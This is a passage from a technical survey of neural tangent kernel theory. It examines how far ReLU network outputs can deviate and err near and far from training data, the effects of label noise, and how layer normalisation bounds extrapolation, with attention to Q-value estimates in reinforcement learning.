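where ‖f‖ is the norm for the deep kernel and γ may depend on the depth. The square root holds at every depth, and the containment in the other direction means that no better power of the distance is possible. (That other direction needs bias terms. Without them, the two-layer kernel's space lacks some of the functions in the Laplace space, as Bietti and Mairal found. The upper limit on roughness is unaffected.)

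Chen and Xu also consider kernels in which the distance in the exponent is raised to a power p below 1, which gives them an even sharper peak. They prove that a smaller power gives a larger function space on the sphere. Deep ReLU kernels do not belong with these rougher kernels, because they have the same function space as the Laplace kernel. Depth therefore does not lower the exponent in the way the 2^(−L) estimate allows.

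Eigenvalues give another way to compare the two kernels. A function on the sphere can be split into spherical harmonics, which are waves of increasing frequency, much as a sound can be split into pure tones. The squared function norm is the sum of the squared wave amplitudes, each divided by the kernel's eigenvalue at that frequency. In D dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall in proportion to frequency to the power −D, and so do the non-zero high-frequency eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel. A high-frequency wave of a given amplitude therefore adds the same amount to the squared norm under both kernels, up to a constant factor. Conflicting labels at nearby inputs force the function to contain such waves, which is another way to see why the norm rose to 24.7 in the example on the circle.

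The paper with the 2^(−L) estimate also contains evidence that depth does little harm away from the sphere. Li, Yu and colleagues prove that for inputs spread over ordinary D-dimensional space, with a density that meets mild conditions, the i-th eigenvalue of the deep ReLU kernel falls in proportion to i^(−(D+1)/D), whatever the number of layers. This is the same rate as on the sphere, and it does not worsen with depth, although the shrinking exponent would suggest that it does. An eigenvalue rate describes average roughness over the whole input distribution and does not by itself limit the deviation at a particular point.

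A similar bound holds for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. For a ReLU network with n convolutional layers, Bietti and Mairal prove that the feature distance is at most (n + 1)‖x − x′‖ plus a term of order n^(5/4) times √(‖x‖ ‖x − x′‖). They also computed exact feature distances between handwritten digits and slightly deformed copies, using networks with two convolutional layers. For small deformations, the distance grew faster under the full NTK than under the kernel for training only the last layer, as expected, because a square root grows faster than a linear function near zero.

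## When a small deviation means a small error

The distance bound limits the deviation, but someone who acts on a Q-value cares about the error |f(x) − f*(x)|, where f* is the true function. A proof about the network alone can't bound this error, because infinitely many functions fit the training labels but differ at x, and any of them could be the true one. Bounding the error requires an assumption about either the true function or where new inputs come from.

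### Adding up the changes

The simplest bound uses the triangle inequality, with x* again the nearest training input:

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x*)| + |f(x*) − f*(x*)| + |f*(x*) − f*(x)|.

The right side adds the deviation, the error at the training point x*, and the change in the true function between the two points. If the network has fitted its labels, its error at x* is the error in the label of x*. Bounding the change in the true function requires knowledge of the task. For example, if f* has Lipschitz constant L, the change is at most L d.

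Such knowledge can be hard to get for a Q-function. A walking robot may recover from one lean but fall over after a slightly larger one, so the true value can drop steeply over a short distance.

Even if L is known, this argument can show only that the network is not much worse than copying the label at x*, the nearest training point, not that it is better. Copying that label gives an error of at most L d plus the error in the label. The bound on the network's error is the same sum plus the deviation.

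The triangle inequality greatly overestimates the error in the earlier example of two training points on the unit circle, with label +1 at angle 0 and −1 at angle 1. Suppose the true function is cos t − 1.83 sin t, which passes through both labels. Between angles 0 and 0.1, it falls by 0.188, while the network's output falls by 0.174. The triangle inequality adds these changes to give an error bound of 0.362, but the actual error at angle 0.1 is only 0.013 because both functions fall by nearly the same amount.

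### Kernel interpolation at a single point

A better bound is available if the labels are exact, yᵢ = f*(xᵢ), and f* has a finite function norm. The trained output is a weighted sum of labels, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with weights w = K⁻¹K(X, x). Since f* is linear in the features,

f*(x) − f(x) = ⟨β*, Φ(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ)⟩,

where β* is the coefficient vector of f*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

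|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ‖f*‖ · P(x), with P(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ)‖.

For arbitrary weights, the squared length on the right is K(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ wᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Setting its derivatives to zero gives w = K⁻¹K(X, x), exactly the weights of the trained network, and the minimum is

P(x)² = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ K(X, x).

P(x) is therefore the shortest distance from Φ(x) to any weighted sum of the training features, a fact that *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) states as a lemma. One possible choice of weights is 1 on x* and 0 on every other training input. The minimum can't exceed the value for this choice, so

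P(x) ≤ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x*)‖ ≤ √(r d) + 2d.

This is the bracket from the distance bound, now multiplying ‖f*‖ instead of ‖f‖ and limiting the error instead of the deviation.

In the two-point example, the weights at angle 0.1 are 0.928 on the nearer label and 0.102 on the further one. P is 0.258 there, slightly below the feature distance of 0.288 to the nearest training point. P depends only on the inputs. Moving the second training point to angle 0.01 raises P at angle 0.1 only to 0.268, but it raises the trained function's norm from 1.4 to 24.7. The conflict between the labels affects ‖f*‖, which must also be at least 24.7 if f* fits both labels.

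The bound can be sharpened. The difference f* − f is zero at every training input, which makes it perpendicular to every training feature and hence to f. By Pythagoras its squared norm is ‖f*‖² − ‖f‖², and

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ √(‖f*‖² − ‖f‖²) · P(x).

A linear function β·x has norm ‖β‖ under the two-layer kernel, so cos t − 1.83 sin t has norm 2.09. At angle 0.1, the original inequality allows an error of up to 0.538, and the sharper one allows up to 0.395. No tighter bound is possible from the same information, because two other functions with the same norm and the same two labels have values of 0.43 and 1.22 at that angle, each about 0.4 from the network's output of 0.83.

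The difficulty in practice is that nobody knows ‖f*‖. The data provide only a lower limit, ‖f‖.

### P(x) as a standard deviation

Suppose f* were a random draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance K. Given its exact values at the training inputs, f*(x) has a normal distribution. Its mean is the kernel formula for the trained output, and its standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is P(x). Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that P(x) is also the largest error that interpolation can make at x over all functions of norm at most 1.

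The two assumptions cannot both hold, because a draw from the process lies outside the kernel's function space with probability one. However, Kanagawa and colleagues review a result showing that, under suitable conditions, the draw lies in a slightly larger space. They also warn that intervals built from P(x) contain the true value with the intended frequency only if the kernel suits the function. P(x) does not depend on the labels, so its scale must be set separately, for example by cross-validation.

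The disagreement among networks with different random starts is a poor estimate of P(x). At angle 0.1 in the two-point example, the outputs of infinitely wide networks with standard initialisation have a standard deviation of 0.061 across random starts, about a quarter of P. This matters for the uncertainty bonuses that some reinforcement learning algorithms add to or subtract from values.

### Which true functions have a finite norm

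The two-layer network without bias terms cannot represent some simple functions. For any weights, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x, because max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u. The network can fit the true function exactly only if that function has the same property, which cos 3t on the circle does not. Bietti and Mairal express this restriction as zero eigenvalues at every odd frequency from 3 upwards. Adding a bias term can remove it.

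With bias terms, the requirement is smoothness, and it gets stricter as the number of input dimensions D grows. On a bounded region, a wave of given amplitude adds to the squared norm in proportion to its frequency to the power D + 1, so a finite norm requires (D + 1)/2 square-integrable derivatives. HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task, has 17 state variables and 6 action variables, so D is 23 and f* needs 12 such derivatives.

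Many Q-functions probably fail this test. A function with a crease, where its slope jumps across a surface, has an infinite norm when D is 2 or more. Creases arise easily in control problems, for instance where the best action changes or where a foot touches the ground. The bound ‖f*‖ · P(x) is then infinite and gives no information, even if the network predicts well.

Computing ‖f‖ = √(yᵀK⁻¹y) on larger and larger subsets of the data gives a partial check on whether f* has a finite norm. If f* is continuous but has an infinite norm, ‖f‖ grows without limit as the data fill the region instead of leveling off. Steady growth suggests that the true function is rough or the labels are noisy, and the bound on the error fails in both cases.

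### Holes in the data and the cost of dimension

How fast does P(x) shrink as data accumulate? The standard results use the fill distance h, the radius of the largest hole in the data near x. More precisely, h is the greatest distance from any point in a fixed ball around x to its nearest training input. Kanagawa and colleagues consider kernels that depend only on x − x′ and whose Fourier transform falls at least as fast as frequency to the power −2s. For small h they prove

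P(x)² ≤ C h^(2s − D).

For the Laplace kernel, s is (D + 1)/2, so P(x) is at most a multiple of √h. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the NTK, which is not a function of x − x′, but the same √h rate follows from the inequality P(x) ≤ √(r d) + 2d, since d is never larger than h. A smoother kernel has a larger s and a faster rate because its interpolant can use data on all sides of x. With the sharply peaked ReLU kernel, neighbours beyond the nearest one improve the constant but not the rate.

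If n training points are evenly spaced in D dimensions, the gaps between them have a size proportional to n^(−1/D). When a bound scales with the square root of the distance to the nearest training point, halving the bound means cutting that distance to a quarter, which takes 4^D times as much data.

| Dimension | Shrinkage of gaps when the data double | Data needed to halve a square-root bound |
|---|---|---|
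| 2 | 29% | 16 times |
| 5 | 13% | 1,024 times |
| 10 | 7% | about 1 million times |
| 23 | 3% | about 7 × 10¹³ times |

A grid of a million points in 23 dimensions has fewer than two points along each axis, so most inputs in such a space are not close to any data point.

A better algorithm would not give a faster worst-case rate. Kanagawa and colleagues cite a theorem by Novak on functions on the D-dimensional unit cube with s square-integrable derivatives. If an algorithm uses n function values, its largest error over all such functions of norm at most 1 can't fall faster than n^(−(s/D − 1/2)). With s = (D + 1)/2, this is n^(−1/(2D)), the same rate that the square root gives.

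Real data may do better because they often lie near a surface with fewer dimensions. A robot's joint angles and speeds are strongly related, and a policy that acts in a regular way adds little variety. If the surface has 5 dimensions, the table's row for 5 applies. This helps at inputs on the surface, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) action may lie off it. In that case, the nearest-point distance cannot fall below the distance to the surface, however many similar trajectories someone records. Reducing it further would require data with different actions.

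### Average error over the data distribution

The most widely cited guarantee for networks in the NTK regime avoids the cost of dimension by averaging over inputs. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, a separate paper from their work on exact computation, study a two-layer ReLU network under these conditions:

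- The n training pairs are independent draws from one distribution, with inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1.
- Gradient descent trains only the incoming weights, from a small random start, for long enough to fit the labels. The outgoing weights stay fixed at +1 or −1.
- The width exceeds a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure and λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix.
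- The loss lies between 0 and 1, is zero for a correct prediction, and changes by at most the change in the prediction.

The matrix H∞ has entries xᵢ·xⱼ (π − θᵢⱼ)/2π, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the random start, the expected loss on a new draw from the same distribution is at most

√(2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n) + O(√(log(n/(λ₀δ)) / n)).

The leading term is a multiple of a function norm divided by √n. This norm differs from √(yᵀK⁻¹y) only in replacing K with H∞, the kernel matrix for training the incoming weights alone, in a different scaling.

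The norm matters because it measures how far training moves the weights. Arora and colleagues prove that the total movement is at most B = √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y), plus terms that vanish for wide networks with small initial weights. The Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks within that distance of their initial weights could match labels chosen by coin flips, is about B/√(2n). By a standard theorem, a network that fits its training data has an expected loss of at most about twice that.

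The bound is lower for labels that reflect real structure than for arbitrary ones. On pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs), Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones. The leading term and the test error rose in almost the same way. They also proved that for some true functions, B stays below a fixed limit however large n is. For a label α(β·x)ᵖ, with p equal to 1 or an even number, B is at most 3p|α| ‖β‖ᵖ. Halving the bound for such a function takes about four times as much data, whatever the number of dimensions.

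This is consistent with the factor of 7 × 10¹³, which applies to the worst point in the largest hole and the least favourable true function of a given norm. An average, by contrast, gives little weight to points that rarely occur.

A bound on the average loss is of little use for a single OOD action, because the formula contains no distance and doesn't refer to a particular x. Suppose the bound limits the expected loss to 0.05. Inputs with a total probability of 0.05 could then all have the maximum loss of 1, provided the loss is zero elsewhere. OOD actions have almost no probability under the data distribution, so the theorem permits any error on them.

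### What label noise does to the function norm

Now let the labels be yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the errors ξᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². In Q-learning, chance in the rewards and next states produces such noise. The expected squared norm of the trained function is

E[yᵀK⁻¹y] = f*(X)ᵀK⁻¹f*(X) + σ² Σᵢ 1/P₋ᵢ(xᵢ)²,

where P₋ᵢ is the function P computed from all training inputs except xᵢ. The noise term follows from a standard formula for the diagonal of an inverse matrix. A training input with a close neighbour has a small P₋ᵢ and contributes a large term. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and two training points on the unit circle, the noise adds 0.013 to the expected squared norm if the points are 1 radian apart, and 3.05 if they are 0.01 radians apart.

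As n grows, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/D). Each term in the sum is then at least of order n^(1/D), so the squared norm grows at least like n^(1 + 1/D). In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit of the same order for the corresponding space of smooth functions. The distance bound multiplies the norm by the square root of the gap, and the product grows like √n. With noisy labels, collecting more data therefore loosens the bound at a typical new input, even though that input is closer to its nearest training point.

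The norm grows regardless of how the labels are fitted. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that, for any bounded kernel on the sphere, every method whose training error tends to zero on noisy labels produces a solution with norm of order at least √n. This growth also undermines the average-error bound. The diagonal entries of H∞ are all 1/2, so the expected value of 2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n is at least 4σ², and the bound's leading term stays at roughly 2σ or more at any sample size.

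### Does more data average the noise away?

A bound that fails to shrink may be loose, so the behaviour of the trained function itself needs a separate proof. According to the review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), NTK interpolation with a two-layer ReLU network on one-dimensional data is approximately linear interpolation. A prediction a fraction w of the way between two neighbours combines their label noise with weights 1 − w and w, which gives a variance of σ²(w² + (1 − w)²). The average variance over the gap is two thirds of σ², and it stays the same as more data narrow the gaps.

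The evidence in higher fixed dimensions is similar. The review lists failures of least-norm interpolation with the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions and with several related kernels. Li, Yu and colleagues study multilayer ReLU networks trained to convergence on noisy labels, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They prove that the mean squared error can't fall as fast as n^(-c) for any c > 0, though it could still fall very slowly.

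Karhadkar and colleagues rule out even this for functions in Sobolev spaces, which contain functions with a given number of integrable derivatives. They show that if a function fits the noisy labels and its norm is within a factor γ of the smallest possible, its excess error (its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor) stays above a positive constant as n grows. The theorem also covers the ReLU NTK with bias terms when D is odd and at least 3, because the NTK norm and the Sobolev norm agree up to a constant factor on a bounded region.

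The proof shows that a network can be wrong because its outputs stay close to its training outputs. Around each training point with a bad label, a function of nearly minimal norm can't move away from that label quickly, and the less it deviates, the further the error spreads. The function stays wrong throughout a ball whose radius is proportional to n^(−1/D). There are about n such balls, each with a volume of order 1/n, so together they fill a fixed share of the space.

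The constant in the theorem may be very small. For the NTK it is proportional to γ^(−2D), so in 23 dimensions, doubling γ divides the guaranteed minimum error by 2⁴⁶. The theorem shows that the error does not vanish, but not how large it is in a real problem. It also does not cover settings where the dimension grows with n. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof that two-layer networks can fit flipped labels harmlessly once D exceeds roughly n² log n, which is far more dimensions than any Q-network has for its data.

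### Stopping early, or fitting the noise in narrow spikes

Training can stop before the network fits the noise. Li, Yu and colleagues prove that a wide network stopped at the right time reaches the best possible rate. If f* has a finite norm, the mean squared error falls like n^(−(D + 1)/(2D + 1)), so halving it takes about four times as much data when D is 23. One can choose the stopping time using held-out data.

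They also bound the largest error over a bounded input region, which is closer to the guarantee needed for a single Q-value. The bound's convergence rate is zero if f* only has a finite norm, and becomes useful only for smoother functions. The bound applies only to the region the data come from.

Stopping early also limits the deviation. An argument by Park and colleagues, rewritten for the squared error ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², shows that the function norm after training time t is at most ‖y‖ √(t/2). The deviation is then at most

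‖y‖ √(t/2) · (√(r d) + 2d),

even if two nearly identical inputs have conflicting labels. The price is that f(x*) no longer equals the label at x*, so the training error in the triangle inequality has to be measured.

Some methods other than least-norm interpolation with a fixed kernel can also fit noisy labels exactly without harm. One old method predicts by averaging all the labels, with weights that fall as a power of distance. According to *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025), the noise averages out if that power equals the input dimension and leaves a lasting error otherwise.

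Park and colleagues obtain a similar result with a ReLU network by changing its random initialization. A small fraction of the hidden units start with ordinary Gaussian weights. The rest are each initially active only on a cap of the sphere much smaller than the spacing between data points. The ordinary units learn a smoothed estimate of f*, and the local units add a narrow spike at each training input to make up the difference between that estimate and the label. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, both the training error and the excess error tend to zero. In a numerical illustration of the corresponding kernel method in three dimensions, the mean excess error fell from 14% of the noise variance with 250 points to 0.55% with 4,000.

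The width that the proof shows to be sufficient grows at least as fast as n⁸, and the training time is about n³, both of which are unrealistic. But the proof does show that a large deviation can come with a small error. At a badly labelled training point the output equals the bad label, and just outside the spike around that point it returns to nearly the true value. The error there is small because the output has moved away from the bad label by about the size of the noise, over a distance close to zero.

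## What is proved about inputs far from all training data

For large d, the term 2d in the distance bound outgrows √(r d), so the bound allows the deviation to grow in proportion to the distance. The outputs of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms do grow this way, because the network is homogeneous under the kernel formula of Bietti and Mairal, meaning that f(cx) = c f(x) for every positive c. If a training input x₁ has the label 5, the output at 100x₁ is 500.

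The distance bound is nearly tight here. If x₁ is the only training input and y₁ is its label, the function norm is |y₁|/(√2 ‖x₁‖). At 101x₁ the deviation is 100|y₁|, and the bound is about 148|y₁|. A sharper proof could lower the constant, but the bound would still have to grow with distance.

### Straight lines along every direction

With bias terms, f(cx) = c f(x) no longer holds exactly, because the constant 1 appended to each input does not grow with the input. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime still approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. At distance t from the origin, the slope differs from its limit by at most a constant multiple of 1/t.

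The appended constant explains the convergence. Let v be a direction and F the trained function of the extended input, which does scale. Then

f(tv) = F(tv, 1) = t · F(v, 1/t).

As t grows, the last entry tends to zero and the slope tends to F(v, 0). For a fixed training set, the convergence is faster than the theorem requires. Every extended training input ends in 1, so none points in the direction (v, 0), and F is smooth near it. Expanding in powers of 1/t gives a straight line plus a remainder of order 1/t, whose slope is of order 1/t².

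When a network is trained on a single input at 1 on the number line, with label 1, the slope of its output is 0.420 just to the right of that input, 0.4531 at 10 and 0.45456 at 100, with a limit of 0.45458. To the left, the output eventually falls by 0.045 for each unit of distance. Although its only training label is 1, the network predicts about 46 at 100 and −4.5 at −100.

The bias delays the growth only for small inputs. In the parametrisation that Ziomek and colleagues use, the variance of a first-layer unit is ‖x‖²/D + σ_b², where σ_b sets the size of the biases. Their experiments use σ_b² = 0.01, so for HalfCheetah, with D = 23 input dimensions, the bias term would be larger than the input term only when ‖x‖ is below about 0.48.

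### When the straight line is right

Extrapolating along straight lines can be exactly right if the true function is linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* gives a condition for this that a finite dataset can meet. If the labels come from β·x and the training inputs include an orthogonal basis (D perpendicular vectors) and the negative of each basis vector, then the trained network equals β·x everywhere.

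For the kernel without biases, a short proof shows that the least-norm solution is β·x. The odd part of f, ½(f(x) − f(−x)), is always linear in x, which is the restriction that ruled out cos 3t earlier. The labels at the basis vectors and their negatives force this linear function to be β·x. The even part, ½(f(x) + f(−x)), is orthogonal to β·x in the kernel's space, so it can only add to the function norm. Since β·x already fits every label, the even part of the least-norm solution is zero. The proof doesn't require the inputs to be orthogonal, so it also holds for any D linearly independent inputs and their negatives.

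The training set needs to include the negative inputs too. Suppose a network with no biases takes a single number x as input and is trained only on the label 1 at x = 1. It then outputs x for positive x and 0 for negative x. If the true function is f(x) = x, the network is correct at 100 but off by 100 at −100.

A second theorem in the same paper does not need the matched pairs but requires far more data. The true function is again linear, and the training inputs come from a distribution that covers every direction from the origin. As the number of training inputs tends to infinity, the network converges to the true function. With finitely many inputs, a small error usually remains and grows with distance from the origin. Without biases, the network's output and the true function both scale with the length of x, so an error of 0.01 at length 1 becomes an error of 1 at length 100 in the same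 direction.

A network without biases can also learn some nonlinear functions far from the training data. One is the length ‖x‖, which is straight along every ray from the origin and has a finite function norm under this kernel, so the network can learn it if the training data densely covers all directions. The network cannot match a function that bends along a ray this far out. For example, given the label 1 at the input 1, it outputs 10 at the input 10, where x² is 100.

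If rewards are bounded, a true Q-function cannot grow linearly forever. When no reward exceeds R in absolute value, no true Q-value exceeds R/(1 − γ) in absolute value, where γ is the discount factor. This bound is 100 for R = 1 and γ = 0.99. A network output that keeps growing linearly along a ray must eventually exceed it.

### Unbounded outputs without layer normalisation

Ziomek and colleagues prove a more general result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth. The activation φ must be homogeneous of degree p > ½, which means that φ(cu) = cᵖφ(u) for every positive c. For any such network, there is a finite training set such that, after training, the network's average output over random initializations has no upper limit in size across all inputs.

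The kernel grows like ‖x‖ to the power pᴸ, where L is the number of hidden layers. For the ReLU, p is 1, so growth stays linear at every depth. For the squared ReLU, p is 2, so the output of a network with three hidden layers can grow like the eighth power of the distance.

One training input with a non-zero label is enough to prove the theorem, because the expected output at cx₁ is y₁K(cx₁, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), and the numerator grows without limit as c increases. The printed proof is meant to cover every dataset whose inputs have positive inner products and whose labels are not all zero, but this stronger claim is false. When inputs are single numbers, the output has one limiting slope in each of two directions, and both slopes are linear functions of the labels. For any three positive training inputs, some choice of labels that are not all zero therefore makes both slopes zero, and the output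 of a two-layer ReLU network levels off on both sides. The theorem is still true because it requires only that the output grow without limit for some dataset.

### Why one layer normalisation bounds the kernel

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values, separately for each input, to zero mean and unit variance. Suppose it directly follows the first linear layer, whose units compute

zⱼ = wⱼ·x/√D + σ_b bⱼ

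with standard normal weights wⱼ and biases bⱼ. Across a very wide layer these values have mean zero and standard deviation

s(x) = √(‖x‖²/D + σ_b²).

Layer normalisation therefore replaces zⱼ with zⱼ/s(x). The values that enter the next layer have unit variance whatever the length of x, so the parameter gradients of all later layers stop growing as x gets longer.

The first layer's parameters come before the normalisation, and their gradient has two factors. One is the extended input (x/√D, σ_b), whose length is s(x). The other is the rate at which the output responds to the zⱼ, which carries a factor 1/s(x) because a fixed change in zⱼ has less effect after division by a larger number. The first layer therefore contributes a constant times s(x)²/s(x)² to K(x, x), which does not grow with s(x).

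The same cancellation happens if the normalisation comes later in the network. After h hidden layers, the numerator and the denominator both grow like ‖x‖ to the power 2pʰ, and their ratio tends to a finite limit. It also stays bounded at moderate distances. Ziomek and colleagues conclude that K(x, x) ≤ C for all inputs, where C depends on the architecture but not on the data. (Their derivative of the normalisation step is wrong in the appendix, where a matrix of rank one becomes a multiple of the identity. The factor 1/s(x) is right, and the argument needs nothing else from it.)

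The result also holds for activations such as GELU and Swish, which behave like the ReLU for large inputs. If the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, almost any architecture can come after these layers.

In that arrangement, the kernel depends only on the angle between the extended inputs (x/√D, σ_b) and (x′/√D, σ_b). For one hidden layer of ReLUs, it equals κ evaluated at the cosine of this angle, which is the usual formula without the two lengths in front. As x moves outwards along a ray, the direction of its extended input approaches a limit, so the output approaches a constant that can differ from ray to ray. The table, calculated from the closed-form kernel, shows the effect on the example with label 1 at input 1, for σ_b = 1.

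| Input | No biases | With biases | With biases and layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.02 | 0.706 |
| 100 | 100 | 45.9 | 0.649 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 455 | 0.644 |

With layer normalisation, no feature vector is longer than √C, so no two are more than 2√C apart, and the deviation is at most 2√C times the function norm. Close to the data, the distance bound still contains a square root, because hidden units still switch on and off between nearby inputs.

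### From a bounded kernel to a bounded output

The expected output is the inner product of Φ(x) with the coefficient vector β, whose length is the function norm. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

|E f(x)| ≤ ‖Φ(x)‖ · √(yᵀK⁻¹y) ≤ √C · ‖y‖/√λ ≤ √(Cn/λ) · max|y|,

where n is the number of training inputs and λ the smallest eigenvalue of K. The last step uses ‖y‖ ≤ √n · max|y|. The right side doesn't contain x, so the limit holds at any distance from the data.

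Theorem 3.3 of Ziomek and colleagues gives a different formula, n√(C · max|y|/λ), which is wrong. It grows with the square root of the labels, but the expected output is linear in them. Expressing the labels in cents instead of dollars multiplies every expected output by 100 but the formula's limit only by 10. With a single training input x₁, K(x₁, x₁) = C and the label 4, the formula gives a limit of 2, but the network outputs 4 at x₁.

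The proof in the appendix contains three slips. It bounds ‖y‖ by √(n · max|y|) instead of √n · max|y|, the norm of K⁻¹ by 1/√λ instead of 1/λ, and the length of the row K(x, X) by √(Cn) instead of C√n. Correcting these steps gives a bound of (Cn/λ) · max|y|, which is valid but looser than the limit above. The qualitative claim that the expected output stays bounded still holds.

The printed limit is √(n/max|y|) times the corrected one, so it can fail only when the largest absolute label, max|y|, exceeds the number of training points, n. With a million training points and labels in the hundreds, the printed limit holds but is looser than necessary.

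Theorem C.3, the version for other activations and architectures, repeats the formula and adds a second error by moving the absolute value inside the expectation. If all labels are zero, the theorem's limit is zero, but what remains of the random initial function after training is not zero away from the data. The standard deviation of the trained output across random initializations is still bounded over all inputs, because the variance of the initial function at x is one of the terms that make up K(x, x) and so can't exceed C.

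Even the corrected limit is large. The smallest eigenvalue λ of K can't exceed the average eigenvalue, which is at most C, so the limit is at least √n · max|y|. For a million training pairs, that is at least 1,000 times the largest label. Training inputs that lie close together raise the limit further by shrinking λ. For two training inputs at 0 and 0.01 on the number line, with labels +1 and −1, the limit on the output with layer normalisation is 34.9. The actual output at 100 is −3.09, which is well within the limit but outside the range of the labels. Without layer normalisation, the output at 100 is about −309.

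### What the architecture guarantees by itself

The bound cannot be proved from the architecture alone, without analysing training. Ziomek and colleagues show in their Proposition 3.4 that no single limit holds for the outputs of networks with layer normalisation across all inputs and all parameter settings that minimise the training loss, including any settings that gradient descent would never reach.

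A network with four hidden units is enough to see why. For an input x on the number line, let the units compute x, −x, A and −A, where A is a large constant supplied by the biases. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is √((x² + A²)/2). After layer normalisation and the ReLU, let the output layer subtract the second unit from the first and multiply the result by √((1 + A²)/2). The network then computes

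f(x) = x · √((1 + A²)/(x² + A²)).

The output at x = 1 is 1 for every A, so all these networks fit the training point from the table exactly. With A = 1,000, the output at 100 is 99.5, close to what it would be without normalisation. The standard deviation depends mostly on the constants, so layer normalisation divides all moderate inputs by nearly the same number, and the output layer undoes the division. The paper's construction uses the same method inside a larger network.

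A finite network's output is bounded if every path from input to output passes through layer normalisation, so the proposition does not mean that a single trained network of this kind can be unbounded. The normalised values of N units form a vector no longer than √N, and the later layers are continuous, so the output has a maximum. In the example, the output never exceeds √(1 + A²), which is about 1,000 for A = 1,000. But A can be arbitrarily large, and the training data don't restrict it.

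The architecture makes each network's outputs bounded, and the size of the bound depends on the trained weights. Gradient flow in the NTK regime ends at the least-norm solution, and for this training point the corrected limit is 1. If the weights move far from their starting values during training, the network still has a bound, but the theorem no longer gives its size.

### A bounded output can still be wrong

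Which network in the table extrapolates best depends on the true function. If the true function is f(x) = x, the network without biases is exactly right at x = 100 and the one with layer normalisation is wrong by 99.4. If the true function is the constant 1, their errors at x = 100 are 99 and 0.35 respectively. Ziomek and colleagues also note that on some datasets one would want a linear trend to continue far from the data, and they do not claim that layer normalisation solves extrapolation. Both they and *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* also report experiments, which belong with the tests on finite networks.

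For Q-functions, a bound on the output also bounds the error, because the true values are bounded too. The error of the expected output is at most √(Cn/λ) · max|y| + R/(1 − γ) at any distance from the training data. This guarantee is weak because, if R is known, clipping the outputs to between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ) limits the error of any network to 2R/(1 − γ), without any theory of training.

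A bound on the values does not ensure that they are in the right order, which also matters for a policy that favours high values. In the example with labels +1 and −1 at 0 and 0.01, the output of the network with layer normalisation tends to about 3.03 as the input goes to −∞, about three times the highest label in the data. If these inputs were actions available in one state, a policy that maximised the Q-value would choose an untried action over the recorded action with value 1.

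## Tests on networks of finite width and finite step size

The guarantees so far describe an infinitely wide network trained with very small steps. A real network has a finite width m, and its output f_m(x) differs from the infinite-width output f(x) by g(x) = |f_m(x) − f(x)|. Very wide networks trained on small datasets follow the kernel formula closely, but networks of ordinary width trained in the ordinary way often do not, and their kernels change a great deal during training.

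### The distance bound with a gap

Suppose both networks start from zero output. The triangle inequality then turns the distance bound into

|f_m(x) − f_m(x*)| ≤ √(yᵀK⁻¹y) · (√(r d) + 2d) + g(x) + g(x*).

If both networks fit the label at the training point x*, then g(x*) is zero, but the gap at x remains. Lee and colleagues proved the 1/√m bound for inputs of length at most 1 and activations whose derivative is Lipschitz, which excludes the ReLU.

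Their bound on the gap doesn't depend on d, so the combined bound stops shrinking close to the data. In the example with two training points one radian apart, the function norm is 1.417, so a gap of 0.05 is the larger part of the bound whenever d is below about 0.001. The deviation still goes to zero with d, because a finite network is a continuous function, but the theorem no longer bounds how fast.

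The square root, which comes from units that switch between two inputs, also stops applying at very short distances. In a network of m units, an average of mθ/π units switch over an angle θ. With 128 units, an average of 0.4 units switch over 0.01 radians, so usually none switches and the output is exactly linear between the two inputs.

The gap arises because the initial kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by about 1/√m and then drifts during training. Lee and colleagues measured the drift in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. Their theorem allows a drift of order 1/√m, but the measured drift was closer to 1/m. In wide networks, the initial random error is therefore larger than the drift, and computing the kernel from the network's own initial gradients removes that error. Lee and colleagues found that this kernel predicted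 training better than the infinite-width kernel did.

### How wide is wide enough?

The constants in the theorem are much less favourable than the rate. Lee and colleagues require a width of at least

(18 J³ R₀ / λmin²)²,

where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, R₀ is a limit on the initial misfit over the training set, and J measures how quickly the parameter gradients change as the parameters move. The width is proportional to λmin to the power −4. In the example on the circle, moving the second training point from 1 radian to 0.01 radians away lowers λmin from 0.996 to 0.0033. If everything else stayed the same, the required width would rise about 8 billion times. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, so this only illustrates how strongly such conditions depend on close pairs of inputs.

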